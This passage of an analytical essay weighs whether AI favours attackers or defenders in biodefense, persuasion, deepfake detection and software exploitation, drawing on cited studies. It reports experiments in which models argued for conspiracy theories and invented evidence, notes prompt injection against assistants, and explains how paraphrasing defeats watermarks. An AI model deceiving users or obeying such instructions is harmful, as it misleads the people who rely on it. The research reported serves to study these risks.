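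Managed access to biological data has to last much longer than secrecy about a software flaw. Researchers can reveal the details of a flaw weeks after the patch comes out, once users have had time to install it. Nobody can protect whole populations against a pathogen that quickly, so information about how to make one may stay dangerous for decades. Other researchers may well rediscover it in that time, so managed access is better for gaining time to build other defenses than for replacing them.

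### Building the defenses first

Buterin calls his approach *defensive acceleration*. People would speed up the technologies that help defenders more than attackers, rather than slow all technology down. In biology, his examples include clean indoor air and vaccines whose designs anyone can check and reproduce.

OpenAI has adopted the term for a program it started in May 2026. In *Strengthening societal resilience with Rosalind Biodefense*, the company says it will pay for trusted developers to use GPT-Rosalind in defensive work. One of the first is Fourth Eon Biosecurity, which is building software to screen DNA by function. OpenAI is also giving access to the Coalition for Epidemic Preparedness Innovations, the fund that wants vaccines within 100 days. In June it published a broader action plan, *Biodefense in the Intelligence Age* (2026). These announcements describe plans and are not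 yet evidence that the model has made anyone safer.

The two versions of defensive acceleration differ over who should be in control. Buterin wants defenses that work without a trusted authority, because governments and experts can cause harm. He notes that the World Health Organization took years to acknowledge that COVID-19 was airborne. OpenAI's program depends on the company choosing whom to trust. Masks and air filters suit Buterin's approach well because anyone can have them and they are of almost no use to an attacker, while a powerful biological model is harder to share freely.

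Buterin found especially compelling the criticism that if dangerous AI is only a few years away, there won't be time to build all these defenses, so governments must also slow the dangerous technology down. DNA screening and managed access help by delaying attackers while defenders build stockpiles and improve buildings.

### Paying before an attack

Defenders have to buy most of this protection years before they know whether they will need it. Companies put off software patches even though attacks happen every day, and governments have less reason to hurry to prepare for an attack that may never come. Early in the COVID-19 pandemic, the US national stockpile had too few masks for essential workers. Clean air is easier to justify than a warehouse of respirators because it also reduces ordinary illness such as seasonal flu, which Snyder-Beattie estimates kills about half a million people worldwide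 each year.

He thinks people will wear masks when the danger is great enough. In his view, COVID-19 killed millions but wasn't deadly enough to make everyone take strict precautions, whereas SARS, about ten times as deadly, prompted a stronger response. If he is right, respirators will work best against the deadliest pathogens. They may fail against a pathogen that kills one person in a hundred, which could still cause tens of millions of deaths.

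### What filters cannot protect

Clean air does nothing about diseases that spread through mosquitoes, sex or dirty water. Insect nets, condoms and water treatment can block these, and Snyder-Beattie considers them easier to provide than protection for the lungs. That is truer in rich countries than in places where many people still lack safe water.

Filters can't protect wheat fields or outdoor cattle. In *How I think about catastrophic biological risk part I*, Snyder-Beattie attributes less than 5 percent of the risk of the most extreme biological catastrophes to attacks on agriculture. Crop diseases tend to spread slowly, farmers grow many different crops, and scientists can breed or engineer resistant ones. He adds that factories could make enough food from natural gas to keep hundreds of millions of people alive. That might save civilization, but it would feed only a fraction of the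 world's roughly 8 billion people, so an attack on crops could still be a disaster short of the extreme catastrophes his estimate covers.

Pathogens that survive in soil and dust, as mirror bacteria might, are harder to stop than those that spread only between people. Masks can't filter the air at its source when the source isn't an infected person, and isolation doesn't help if the pathogen is already everywhere outdoors. Snyder-Beattie is less confident that a protection factor of 100 would be enough for people working outdoors. Finland and Switzerland have shelters for all their citizens that could keep such pathogens out, but these shelters cover only about 0.2 percent of the world's population.

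The obstacles to stopping a disease that spreads through the air from person to person are mainly money and will. Filters and walls already exist, and no known pathogen can evolve a way through them. Once a country can reliably keep the reproduction number below 1, an attacker gains little by designing a new virus, because the new virus can't cause a pandemic there either. Attackers' advantage in starting pandemics is therefore transitional by the definition used for software. They may always be able to harm people at the place of release, who have no warning, and perhaps crops.

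The transition has barely begun. *The four pillars* proposes stockpiling 30 million respirators in the United States by the end of 2027, for less than $500 million. When Snyder-Beattie gave his interview, he was still looking for someone to run the project.

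## Whether AI persuasion favors deceivers over truth-tellers

In persuasion, an attack is an attempt to deceive someone into believing something false, such as that their polling station has moved. Defense means keeping people's beliefs accurate, or correcting them after a deception. Changing someone's mind is not in itself an attack, since doctors do it when they persuade patients to take a medicine. A deceiver can also mislead people without lying, by carefully selecting true facts.

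In persuasion, the offense-defense balance is how much defenders must spend, relative to a deceiver, to keep a false belief from spreading beyond a given share of the public. Experiments measure a major factor in this ratio, how far one conversation can move people toward a true or a false belief, but not the ratio itself.

### Why deceivers might keep their lead

The argument that deceivers have a permanent advantage is that defenders can't patch people's minds the way they patch software, and deceivers can invent rumors faster than anyone can warn people about them. Defenders therefore seem unable to ever counter every deception, at least if they try to refute each claim separately.

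Deceivers also have a wider choice of arguments, because they can make up whatever the listener would find most convincing instead of relying on evidence that exists. Rebutting a claim takes more work than making it. Anyone can say in five seconds that a bridge is unsafe, but an engineer may need days to show that it isn't. By then many people who heard the claim have stopped paying attention. AI may add to these advantages by letting a deceiver tailor messages to each person and test thousands of versions.

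Some of the deceivers' advantage should disappear once both sides have mature tools. AI can write a rebuttal about as easily as a lie, and honest campaigners can also use it to tailor and test their messages. But even with better tools, deceivers can still ignore the facts, and the public has no more time to listen.

### What makes a chatbot persuasive

Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, tested 19 language models on 76,977 British adults and 707 political issues. Participants rated their agreement with a political statement from 0 to 100, talked for an average of nine minutes with a model that tried to persuade them, then rated the statement again. Compared with a control group, models told only to be as persuasive as possible moved people 8.3 points, and models told to supply facts and evidence moved them 10.6 points.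 A month after talking with GPT-4o, people still showed 36 to 42 percent of the original effect.

Giving a model information about the person it was talking to made it less than half a point more persuasive, a smaller effect than many people had feared. The researchers also trained a second model on past conversations to predict which of a dozen possible replies would persuade best, and choosing replies this way made open models 2.3 points more persuasive. With this method, a small open model was at least as persuasive as OpenAI's GPT-4o of August 2024, so a deceiver wouldn't necessarily need a leading company's model.

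The number of checkable claims in a conversation was the best predictor of how persuasive it was, but accuracy tended to fall as the number of claims rose. Across all the models, 81 percent of claims were accurate, but for the March 2025 version of GPT-4o the figure fell from 78 to 62 percent when its instructions emphasized facts. The errors seem to have been a by-product of making so many claims, not the reason the models persuaded people. When the researchers told one model to make up information, it made slightly more false claims and was no more persuasive.

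Bengio and colleagues reported in February 2026 that AI-written content could be as effective as human-written content in experiments. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI with elite competitive debaters, including four world champions. The debaters chose the issues, prepared for about eight hours and could win up to £1,000. They moved people 8.3 points, and AI moved people 4.6 points more than the debaters did. The AI's advantage disappeared when the researchers made it write as slowly and briefly as a person, which cut its checkable claims from about 37 to 12 per conversation.

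Listeners were bad at noticing false claims. The share of a persuader's claims that were false had almost no correlation with whether listeners thought the persuader had lied (0.05, where 1 is a perfect correlation). False claims were also about as strongly associated with persuasion as true ones. This helps a deceiver most when the honest case is weak, because an honest advocate would run out of supporting facts, while a deceiver could make up more.

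But these experiments were about political opinions, and people can often find facts to support either side of a political issue. To test whether truth has an advantage, researchers need claims that are either true or false.

### Arguing for and against the same conspiracy theories

Many psychologists thought that people believe in conspiracy theories because the theories meet some psychological need, so facts would do little to change their minds. Costello, Pennycook and Rand tested this in *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI* (2024) by having believers discuss their theory with a language model. Participants described the theory in their own words, and the model responded to the details they gave (Carnegie Mellon University, *DebunkBot Uses AI to Make Belief In Conspiracy Theories Crumble*). Their belief fell and was still lower two months later. In comments published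 by New Zealand's Science Media Centre, one expert asked whether AI would be just as persuasive at increasing belief in conspiracy theories.

Later studies repeated the original result in harder cases. *Reducing belief in conspiracy theories as they unfold using large language models* (2026) covered theories about the first attempt to assassinate Donald Trump and the killing of the activist Charlie Kirk. Conversations with AI reduced belief by about 7 points out of 100 compared with conversations about something unrelated, and they worked better than a list of facts. Antisemitic conspiracy theories are much older and often tied to religion or ideology, but Rabb, Levontin and colleagues reduced belief in them too, in an experiment with 1,224 American adults who endorsed one.

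Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) answered the expert's question in *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*. They recruited 3,996 Americans for four studies. Each participant named a conspiracy theory they were unsure about, meaning they rated their belief in it between 25 and 75 out of 100. The researchers then randomly assigned them to talk with a model that argued either for the theory or against it. About nine in ten of the theories in the first three studies were false when the researchers checked them. In every study except the third, the researchers allowed the models to invent evidence for either side. The table shows the average change in belief.

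| Model | Arguing for the theory | Arguing against it |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, safeguards removed | +13.6 | −12.1 |
| GPT-4o, standard version | +11.9 | −12.9 |
| GPT-4o, told to use only accurate claims | +4.6 | −11.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | +23.2 | −17.1 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | +16.1 | −25.3 |
| Grok 4 | +20.9 | −18.5 |

In the first two rows, the effects in the two directions are so close that the difference could easily be due to chance. The newer models moved people further, some more in one direction and some more in the other, so neither truth nor falsehood had a consistent advantage on average. Participants also rated the arguments for conspiracy theories as stronger and more informative than the arguments against them.

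The third row suggests why. When both sides had to use accurate claims, arguing against conspiracy theories worked more than twice as well as arguing for them. So the facts favor the truth, but letting the model invent evidence roughly cancels that advantage. Requiring accuracy made the case for the theories less persuasive partly because the model sometimes ended up arguing against them. But even when it did argue for the theory, its effect was only 64 percent of the standard version's.

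A deceiver who can't invent evidence can still mislead people to some extent by having a model arrange true facts to suggest a false conclusion. Most of what GPT-4o said in favor of conspiracy theories was accurate, even when it was allowed to lie. Among the newer models, Claude made the fewest false claims (41 percent, compared with 82 percent for Grok and 89 percent for Gemini) and persuaded people the most. Three models are too few to establish a pattern, but a fact-checker who looks only for false statements would miss a good deal of deception.

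There were two signs of an advantage for truth. The first was that arguments against the theories were more likely to change someone's mind completely. In the first study, they moved 16 percent of people by at least 40 points, compared with 7 percent for arguments in favor. The second was in what people would tell others. In the fourth study, participants wrote a social media post about the theory before and after the conversation and rated how likely they were to share it. After hearing arguments against the theory, the share who would publish a post supporting it fell by 24 percentage points. After hearing arguments in favor from Claude, Gemini or Grok, it rose by only 4 to 9 points, which could have been chance. The posts were imaginary, but if people behave similarly online, false beliefs will spread more slowly than the changes in private belief suggest.

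### Reaching the people who were deceived

Corrections also worked. After the conversations in favor of a theory, Costello and colleagues told participants that the AI had probably misled them, and a second AI conversation rebutted its false claims. In the first study, belief fell by 19 points, to about 6 points below its level before either conversation. But the conditions were ideal for a correction, which came within minutes, reached every participant, and began with an admission that real deceivers don't make. The researchers also didn't check whether the effect lasted.

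Outside an experiment, defenders have to find the people who need a correction. Suppose a deceiver's chatbot talks to 1,000 people in a city of a million, at 10 cents a conversation, and one honest conversation cancels one deceptive one. If defenders know whom the deceiver reached, they can undo the damage for the same $100, a balance of 1. If they don't know, they must offer the conversation to everyone for $100,000, a balance of 1,000, even though the two sides argue equally well. Publishing one correction for the whole city would cost less, but many people would never read it.

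Most of the deceiver's advantage in this example comes from choosing whom to talk to, about what, and when, so better arguments from defenders would do little to reduce it. Defenders would do better if people came to them with their doubts, or if defenders were already talking with those people when the deceiver first made contact.

### When knowing the subject helps

People can resist deception better when they know something about the subject. Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, asked about 1,000 people questions on science, logic and probability, each with two possible answers. An adviser, usually an AI, then argued for one of the answers. Among people who disagreed with the AI and were 50 percent confident in their answer, the AI was almost equally persuasive whether it was right or wrong. Among those who were 90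 percent confident, it was about 17 percentage points more likely to change their minds when it was right. Most of that difference arose because people who were confident and correct were hard to mislead.

In one of the experiments, human advisers persuaded 65 percent of those who disagreed with them when arguing for the right answer, but only 33 percent when arguing for the wrong one. For GPT-5 the figures were 78 and 63 percent. The experiment was too small to confirm that the gap is narrower for AI. A narrower gap would hurt defenders, because ordinary liars often struggle to explain a false claim and a fluent model could do it for them.

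### Hearing both sides

Each of these conversations had only one persuader. In a *debate*, two AI systems argue for opposite answers and a judge decides which answer is right. AI safety researchers proposed debate as a way for people to supervise systems that know more than they do. The researchers hoped that lying convincingly would be harder than exposing a lie.

Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, tested AI debate with 68 people, half of whom held mainstream views about COVID-19 and half skeptical ones. Participants judged claims about the disease after either a debate or a conversation with a single AI adviser that argued for the right answer about half the time. Debate raised their accuracy from 63 to 70 percent, while the single adviser slightly lowered it. The adviser did the most harm when it argued for the wrong answer to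 people who had started out right, only 49 percent of whom kept the correct answer. Debate helped skeptics and people with mainstream views about equally.

Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, found a similar result for little-known scientific and technological developments. Debate raised people's accuracy from 41 to 58 percent, while a single adviser again brought no improvement. Combining several people's votes after a debate, with more weight for the confident ones, raised accuracy from 46 to 65 percent. But Carro and colleagues note that earlier results are mixed. When the debaters have no information that the judge lacks, debate doesn't consistently do better than asking the judge without a debate.

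Debate therefore seems to give truth-tellers a modest advantage that they lack when a listener hears from only one persuader. Even so, about four in ten individual judges in Carro and colleagues' experiment chose the wrong answer. Deceivers online can also avoid anyone who might rebut them, whereas a court can make both sides appear before the same jury.

### From experiments to elections

Lin, Czarnek and colleagues (2025), in *Persuading voters using human-artificial intelligence dialogues*, had voters in the 2024 American presidential election and the 2025 Canadian and Polish elections talk with a model that supported one of the two leading candidates. The conversations changed voters' preferences more than traditional video advertisements typically do, and about a third of the effect lasted more than a month. According to Nature Asia (2025), facts about policy persuaded people better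 than arguments about a candidate's personality, and the models supporting right-wing candidates made more inaccurate claims in all three countries.

These experiments measured what people told researchers, and they don't show that AI changed any election result. The participants knew that the AI would try to persuade them, and Nature Asia cautions that the effects might not carry over to real politics. There is some evidence that AI can also change what people do. In an experiment by Hackenburg and colleagues, people could give part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Talking with AI raised the average donation by 21 pence, compared with 7 pence for professional fundraisers. When the researchers offered a new choice about four and a half months later, neither effect was detectable.

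A political campaign would find it much harder than a paid study to get people to talk to a chatbot. In Hackenburg and colleagues' 2026 experiments, the typical conversation lasted 14 minutes. Suppose a campaign persuaded 2 percent of voters to talk to its chatbot for that long, and one in 20 of them switched from the rival candidate. Only one voter in 1,000 would have switched, changing the margin by 0.2 percentage points. That could decide a very close election but not most others. The campaign would also have to hold the conversations close to the election. When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted people again after five to ten months, an effect of 12.9 points had fallen to 1.9.

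Persuasion may also level off as models improve. Hackenburg and colleagues estimated in 2025 that training a model with ten times as much computing power would make it only 1.6 points more persuasive. Changes to later stages of training had larger effects, however, and the newest models in Costello and colleagues' studies moved people more than GPT-4o did, though in conversations about twice as long. A limit on persuasion would reduce the harm deceivers could do, but it wouldn't much change the balance between them and honest persuaders, who would face the same limit.

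Distrust of unfamiliar sources protects people less than one might expect. In Jones and colleagues' comparison, people took the AI's side 83 percent of the time and the human adviser's 65 percent, although 94 percent of those who talked to the AI realized it was one. ScienceUpFirst's *Dialogues with large language models reduce conspiracy beliefs* describes an experiment in which AI could reduce belief in conspiracy theories whether or not people knew they were talking to an AI. But researchers had introduced these advisers to the participants, and people may be warier of a stranger's chatbot that contacts them without warning.

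Companies that run popular chatbots already have a large audience. Hundreds of millions of people start conversations with general-purpose chatbots every week, and some of them discuss politics. A persuasive effect that fades in a few months matters more if people talk to the chatbot again soon, because each conversation can renew it.

### An assistant that checks claims

The same regular contact could make AI assistants a strong defense. An assistant that sees what its user reads could point out a false claim at once, even one that nobody had identified before. It could also look up the missing context when someone uses true facts to mislead. Defenders wouldn't have to guess who had heard a rumor, and users would hear the other side without looking for it. The conspiracy experiments suggest that many people would listen to these corrections.

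Such an assistant must be good enough to recognize the deceiver's false arguments. In Rahman and colleagues' study, AI judges that imitated people with different backgrounds were right 78.5 percent of the time after a debate, compared with 70.1 percent for human judges. But Carro and colleagues found that debate often failed to help models weaker than the debaters, and made some of them less accurate. People with cheap or outdated assistants may therefore be easier to deceive than people with the best ones. An attacker could also give the assistant instructions through prompt injection.

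The assistant must also be honest, and its user may have no way to check that. Jones and colleagues gave some people an AI adviser that argued for the wrong answer four times in a row, then tried to talk them out of a correct answer they were very confident about. Of those who had learned the right answer after each question, 21 percent gave in, compared with 48 percent of those who hadn't. The second group did no better than people whose adviser had been right every time. People usually ask an assistant about things they don't know, and often nobody tells them later whether the answer was right.

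Whoever controls an assistant could therefore mislead its users for a long time. Hackenburg and colleagues warn that AI companies could tilt public debates by deciding which positions their models will argue for, even if everyone has equal access to the models. A government could pressure a company to do the same. Developers can also use this control to protect people. When Costello and colleagues told OpenAI's GPT-5.2 to promote conspiracy theories, it tried to do so in only 21 percent of conversations and usually argued against them, so belief in them fell by 14 points on average. The other three companies' models mostly complied. A safeguard like GPT-5.2's protects people from outsiders who misuse the model, but the developer can still remove the safeguard.

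Outside testers could supply some of the feedback that users lack by asking each assistant thousands of questions with known answers and publishing the results. An assistant that misled people about only one subject, or only in one country, might still pass. Users could also ask assistants from competing companies the same important questions. This would restore some of the benefits of debate, as long as the companies didn't share the same errors or answer to the same government.

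The deceiver's advantage looks temporary where evidence is available and people have honest assistants as capable as the deceiver's. The two sides argue roughly equally well when the deceiver can lie, and an assistant would remove much of the advantage the deceiver gets from choosing the audience. A lasting advantage is more plausible for claims that no assistant can check, such as what a candidate said in a private meeting or what happened at a shooting ten minutes ago. A better model doesn't help much in those cases because the missing evidence has to come from someone who was there.

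## Telling genuine messages from AI-made fakes

AI can fabricate recordings of events such as a shooting, so a recording that appears to come from an eyewitness might not settle what happened. People can check content through *detection*, which means examining the content itself for signs of AI, or *authentication*, which means checking where it came from, for instance whether a particular newspaper published it. Better AI could make some detection permanently impossible, but it does little to help a forger fake a reliable proof of origin.

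### A limit on every detector

A detector gives each text a score, with higher scores for texts that look more like AI. Researchers often grade detectors by the area under the ROC curve (AUROC), which is the probability that a randomly chosen AI text gets a higher score than a randomly chosen human one. A perfect detector has an AUROC of 1, and guessing gives 0.5. Sadasivan and colleagues (2023), in *Can AI-Generated Text Be Reliably Detected?*, showed that for any detector

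AUROC ≤ 1/2 + TV − TV²/2

TV, the *total variation distance* between AI text and human text, is the largest gap any yes-or-no test can produce between the shares of AI and human texts it flags. If the best possible test flags 60 percent of AI texts and 50 percent of human ones, TV is 0.1. If the two kinds of text have identical statistics, TV is 0.

The share of AI texts a detector catches can therefore exceed the share of human texts it wrongly flags by at most TV. The ROC curve plots the first share against the second, and the formula gives the largest area under the curve (AUROC) that this limit allows. A TV of 0.5 allows an AUROC of up to 0.875, while a TV of 0.1 allows only 0.595. The limit is harsher for a school that refuses to accuse more than 1 percent of honest students. It could catch at most 51 percent of AI essays at a TV of 0.5, and at most 11 percent at 0.1.

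If models' writing came close enough to human writing, no improvement in detectors could make up for it, and the attacker's advantage in this contest would be permanent. The formula does not predict how close models will come.

It also applies to one text at a time. Chakraborty, Bedi and colleagues (2023), in *On the Possibilities of AI-Generated Text Detection*, replied that a defender often has many texts from the same source, and that small differences add up. The number of texts needed grows roughly as 1/TV², so halving TV requires about four times as many.

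Suppose a phrase appears in 55 percent of a bot's posts and 45 percent of people's posts, and nothing else distinguishes them. TV is 0.1, and a single post is weak evidence of who wrote it. A social network that counted the phrase in 100 independent posts from one account could tell a bot from a person about five times in six. With 1,000 posts, it would be wrong less than once in 1,000.

In an experiment by Chakraborty and colleagues, giving a simple detector two texts instead of one raised its AUROC from 0.73 to 0.97. Social networks can collect thousands of posts from a suspicious account, but a teacher may have only one essay, and someone who answers the phone has only one call. Attackers can spread their messages over many accounts so that no single account provides much evidence. Posts that resemble one another also add less information than independent ones.

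### Detectors of text

AI text is still far from the point where the limit would matter much. *Frontier models need only one text to unmask its human or AI author* (Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues, 2026) tested detectors on about 36,000 documents. Google's Gemini 4 Carbon and Pangram 4.1, a commercial detector, each caught 97 percent of the texts written entirely by AI. Of 9,687 human texts in English, Gemini wrongly flagged one and Pangram none. By the rule above, TV for these texts must be at least about 0.97.

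Detection has improved along with AI writing. On a smaller sample, GPT-4o identified who had written the prose with 55 percent accuracy, little better than guessing, while Claude Fable 5.2 reached 94 percent. OpenAI's decision to discontinue its own detector is therefore weak evidence of what detectors can do now, though PauseAI cited it as a sign that attackers were winning.

Detectors do worse when AI rewrites something a person wrote, and they can fail suddenly when a new model appears. In *Large Language Model Turnover Undermines Screening for Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Scientific Writing*, Nakajima and Mizuno (2026) had 23 models rewrite 4,000 scientific abstracts from before ChatGPT. They trained detectors on each company's earlier models and set them to wrongly flag 1 percent of human abstracts. The detectors still caught at least 85 percent of the rewrites by 18 of the 20 newer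 models, but only 27 percent of those by GPT-5 and 4 percent of those by Meta's Muse-Glimmer.

A detector trained on Muse-Glimmer's own rewrites caught 97 percent of them. So a deceiver who switches to an unfamiliar model may go unnoticed for a while, but the advantage shrinks once defenders have collected enough of that model's writing. Keeping up is difficult, though, because catching more rewrites can mean wrongly flagging more human writing. When Nakajima and Mizuno ran 23 specialized detectors side by side, the detectors caught nearly every rewrite but also flagged 12 percent of human abstracts. An earlier version of Pangram wrongly flagged only one human abstract in 5,000 but missed 80 percent of Muse-Glimmer's rewrites.

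### Detectors of voices and video

Müller and Choong (2026), in *Eroding Trust in Real Speech*, report that their detector for AI-generated voices was right 94.5 percent of the time across 138 speech-generating systems. Its accuracy fell to about 84 percent for the type of system that dominates open-source speech generation. Müller and Choong warn that such detectors often do poorly on systems they were not trained on.

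Fake videos are harder to detect. Liu, Luan and colleagues (2026), in *Reality Perception Gap*, tested 18 detectors on 10,000 real and fake videos that had been compressed repeatedly, as happens when people share videos on social media. When set to wrongly flag 1 percent of the real videos, the best detector caught 14 percent of the fakes. A platform that used that detector on a million videos, 10,000 of them fake, would catch 1,400 fakes and wrongly flag 9,900 real videos.

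Part of the problem is that the detectors were trained on older fakes, and defenders can fix that. Shykula, Yermakov and colleagues (2026), in *DF26*, retrained a detector on videos from one newer generator. Its AUROC rose to at least 0.93 on videos from three commercial generators it had not been trained on, although retraining on a different generator's videos made the detector slightly worse overall.

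Compression is a more lasting obstacle. Five rounds of compression reduced one leading detector's AUROC from 0.93 to nearly 0.5. Better training may recover some of that loss, but compressing real and fake videos in the same way can never increase the total variation distance (TV) between them, and it usually removes details that distinguish them. A deceiver can also compress a video on purpose.

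### How well people do without tools

People are worse than the best detectors at recognizing AI-made text and voices. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, people who had a five-minute text conversation with GPT-4o took it for a human 77 percent of the time. The table shows results for voices and video. In one of its sources, *Can We Defend Against AI-Generated Video Attacks on Real-World Crisis Events?* (2026), reviewers could also answer "uncertain". Guessing would give two percentages that add up to about 100.

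| Study | Material | Fakes recognized | Genuine items recognized |
|---|---|---|---|
| Müller and Choong | Voices | 71% | 64% |
| *Can We Defend Against AI-Generated Video Attacks on Real-World Crisis Events?* | Videos of crises | 60% | 72% |
| Shykula and colleagues | Silent 5-second videos of speakers | 53% | 76% |
| Liu and colleagues | Compressed videos | 45% | 67% |

In a test by Shykula and colleagues, viewers labeled only 25 percent of one video generator's fakes as fake, about the same rate as for real videos. Three automated detectors still reached an AUROC of about 0.8 on those fakes.

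Müller and Choong also compared their results with a similar experiment from 2021. People were almost as good at recognizing fake voices as before, but their accuracy on genuine ones had fallen from 73 to 64 percent. This growing suspicion helps people who want to deny real evidence. *From AI-Generated Content to Agentic Action* (2026) calls this benefit a "liar's dividend". Someone caught on a genuine recording can claim that AI made it, and the claim becomes more believable as fakes improve.

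### Proving what is genuine

Most authentication relies on *digital signatures*. A newspaper keeps a secret number, the private key, and publishes a matching public key. Its software uses the private key to compute a signature from the exact contents of a file, and anyone can use the public key to check that the signature fits. If someone changes even one pixel, the signature no longer fits, and nobody can feasibly compute a new one without the private key. A forger can imitate the newspaper's style perfectly and still fail, because the check does not depend on TV.

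A valid digital signature on a newspaper's file proves that someone with the newspaper's key signed that exact file. The story could still be false, or the key could have been stolen. Even so, signatures already protect most web browsing and software updates, largely because browsers and phones check them automatically.

*Content credentials* apply the same idea to images, sound and video. A camera or editing program attaches a signed, verifiable record of the file's *provenance*, meaning who made it, how they made it and how people have changed it since. Someone could still get a signed record for a fake by pointing a signing camera at a screen that shows it. More often, the record is lost when someone takes a screenshot or when a website discards hidden data while compressing an upload. Some cameras, phones and image generators now add content credentials, but most of the videos people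 see online have none.

A *watermark* is a hidden pattern that an AI system adds as it produces content. It deliberately restores a statistical difference between AI and human content that would otherwise disappear as models improve. In one method for text, which Chakraborty and colleagues describe, the software uses the preceding words to sort the possible next words into a green list and a red list, and nudges the model toward green. If half of all words are green by chance, a person's 200-word text would contain about 100 green words, while a watermarked one might contain 140. The chance that a person would reach 140 by accident is less than one in ten million.

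But rewriting the text with another model brings the share of green words back toward half. Sadasivan and colleagues found that this could defeat watermark detectors, and that attackers could learn enough of the hidden pattern to add it to human-written text. People can also run openly available models without any watermark. A watermark is therefore fairly good evidence that a text came from a particular company's model, but a missing watermark is very little evidence that a person wrote it.

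Watermarks are spreading anyway. *From Forensics to Ecosystems* (2026) notes that Google uses its SynthID watermark across its commercial AI products, and that the European Union's AI Act requires labels on some synthetic content starting in August 2026. AI companies could also log everything their models produce and check suspicious content against the logs, but the *International AI Safety Report 2026* warns that this would be hard to do at scale, easy to evade and bad for privacy.

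Content credentials have an advantage over watermarks on AI content because an honest photographer wants to keep the credentials attached, while a deceiver wants to remove the watermark. Neither helps much if people ignore the result. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites a study in which warning labels on AI-generated videos raised the share that viewers recognized as AI-generated from 11 percent to only 22 percent. Authentication works best when software or a fixed procedure acts on the result, so that nobody has to notice a label.

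### A cloned voice that asks for a payment

In January 2024, fraudsters used AI-generated participants in a video conference to steal $25 million from the engineering company Arup. Faking a voice call takes even less preparation. *The Age of Sensorial Zero Trust* (2025) explains that a short sample of someone's speech is enough to clone their voice.

Knowing a person's voice is little protection against a clone of it. *Does Cognitive Load Affect Human Accuracy in Detecting Voice-Based Deepfakes?* (2026) reviews an experiment in which people who knew a professor's voice judged a clone of it correctly only 37 percent of the time. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes a study in which listeners took a clone for the real speaker 80 percent of the time. Clones were less convincing in *VIPBench* (2026), where listeners judged a real voice and its clone to be different people in 41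 percent of responses.

Suppose an accountant gets a call from someone who sounds exactly like the company's director and wants $200,000 sent to a new account within the hour. If companies rely on a detector that misses 5 percent of voice clones, a fraudster who calls 100 companies will get past the detector about five times, and more often with a better clone.

Instead, the accountant can hang up and call the director on the number in the company's own records. The real director will know nothing about the payment. The quality of the clone makes no difference, because the accountant is now relying on the phone number, not the voice. The fraudster can still succeed, but only by taking over the director's phone line, altering the company's records or talking the accountant out of calling back. A better voice model helps only with the last of these.

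The check also takes little time. If a company gets 500 such requests a year and each call back takes two people three minutes, the calls add up to 50 hours of work a year. That total stays the same however good the clones become.

The accountant must not call back on a number that the caller provides, or trust the number on the screen, which fraudsters can fake. The rule must also apply to real directors in a hurry, because a fraudster will claim urgency to avoid the check. Families can do the same when a grandchild seems to be calling for money. Banks that accept a voice as proof of identity can require a digital signature from the customer's phone instead. Similar checks help against callers who want a password or access to a network.

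It is hard to know how much money such checks would save, because victims are often too embarrassed to report fraud. But the case shows that attackers can lose their advantage in fraud even if their fakes remain impossible to detect. That advantage is temporary wherever the recipient can insist on proof and the genuine sender can easily provide it.

### When nobody can show where a message came from

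Authentication is much less useful when genuine senders can't identify themselves, and wider adoption could make things worse for them. Suppose there are equal numbers of genuine and fake videos, and no fake has valid credentials. If 5 percent of the genuine videos have credentials, 49 percent of the videos without them are genuine. If 99 percent have credentials, only 1 percent of the videos without them are genuine. Wider adoption would protect most viewers, but they would also learn to dismiss a witness with an old phone or a dissident who has to stay anonymous.

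An anonymous writer can sign with a key that is not linked to a name. The signature proves that today's message comes from the same person as last year's, though not that the person is who they claim to be. A newspaper can also check a source privately and sign the story itself, which helps if readers trust the newspaper.

AI is making it harder to stay anonymous. Desai and colleagues gave Claude Fable 5.2 more than 15,000 confidential reviews of papers for a 2020 machine learning conference, one at a time and with no list of candidates. It named the right reviewer for 55 percent of them. It did far worse with people who had published little. Such guesses could expose a whistleblower, but they can't replace a signature, because an impostor can imitate someone's style.

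Authentication also can't stop people from misleading others with genuine material. Credentials that include a date could show that a video of a riot is five years old, but not that the person filming left out the peaceful crowd across the street. A politician can also sign a false statement. And some fakes, such as sexual images made with AI without the victim's consent, do harm even when everyone who sees them knows they are fake.

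## Whether the transition ends, and what one failure costs

People who say that only the transition is dangerous make two assumptions, either of which could be wrong. The first is that AI tools will mature, so that defenders can catch up and stay caught up. The second is that people will be safe once the offense-defense balance favors defenders.

### When every new model starts another transition

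A defender who has fixed every flaw that the best current model can find is fairly safe from attackers who use the same model. But next year's model may find flaws in the same code that this year's missed, and defenders would again have to fix them before attackers exploited them. If the tools never stopped improving, the transition would never end, even though the attackers' advantage would still count as transitional.

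OpenAI's search of the Linux kernel in mid-October 2026 shows how many more flaws a new model can exploit than its predecessor. Markovic describes the process in *OpenAI’s upcoming AI model built 948 working Linux root exploits* (2026). One group of AI agents picked out the 7 percent of the code that ordinary users can reach and that matters for security. A second group found 2,308 possible flaws there within 12 hours, and a third reproduced 1,724 of them. Other agents then built exploits, which traced back to 948 separate flaws. The run cost $1.2 million, or $1,279 per exploited flaw. With the same setup, OpenAI's earlier model GPT-5.6 Sol had exploited only 166, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Releases GPT-6 Cyber to Approved Defenders* (2026).

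These numbers probably overstate how many flaws earlier searches had missed. The older model may have found some that it could not exploit. Anthropic had also searched the kernel with Mythos Preview months before, and may already have reported some of the 948 to developers who had not yet fixed them. Even so, the newer model gave its users hundreds of working attacks that the older one did not.

The agents also used ten exploitation techniques that were new to OpenAI's researchers and to the outside experts they consulted. Mozilla had been reassured that Mythos Preview found no flaw that an elite human researcher could not have found. The new techniques do not refute this, since they are ways of using flaws and not new kinds of flaw, but they are a reason to doubt that attackers will be limited to what skilled humans can do.

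### What could end the cycle

The cycle would end if defenders ran out of flaws to fix, if models stopped getting better at finding them, or if defenders got each new model early enough to finish their repairs.

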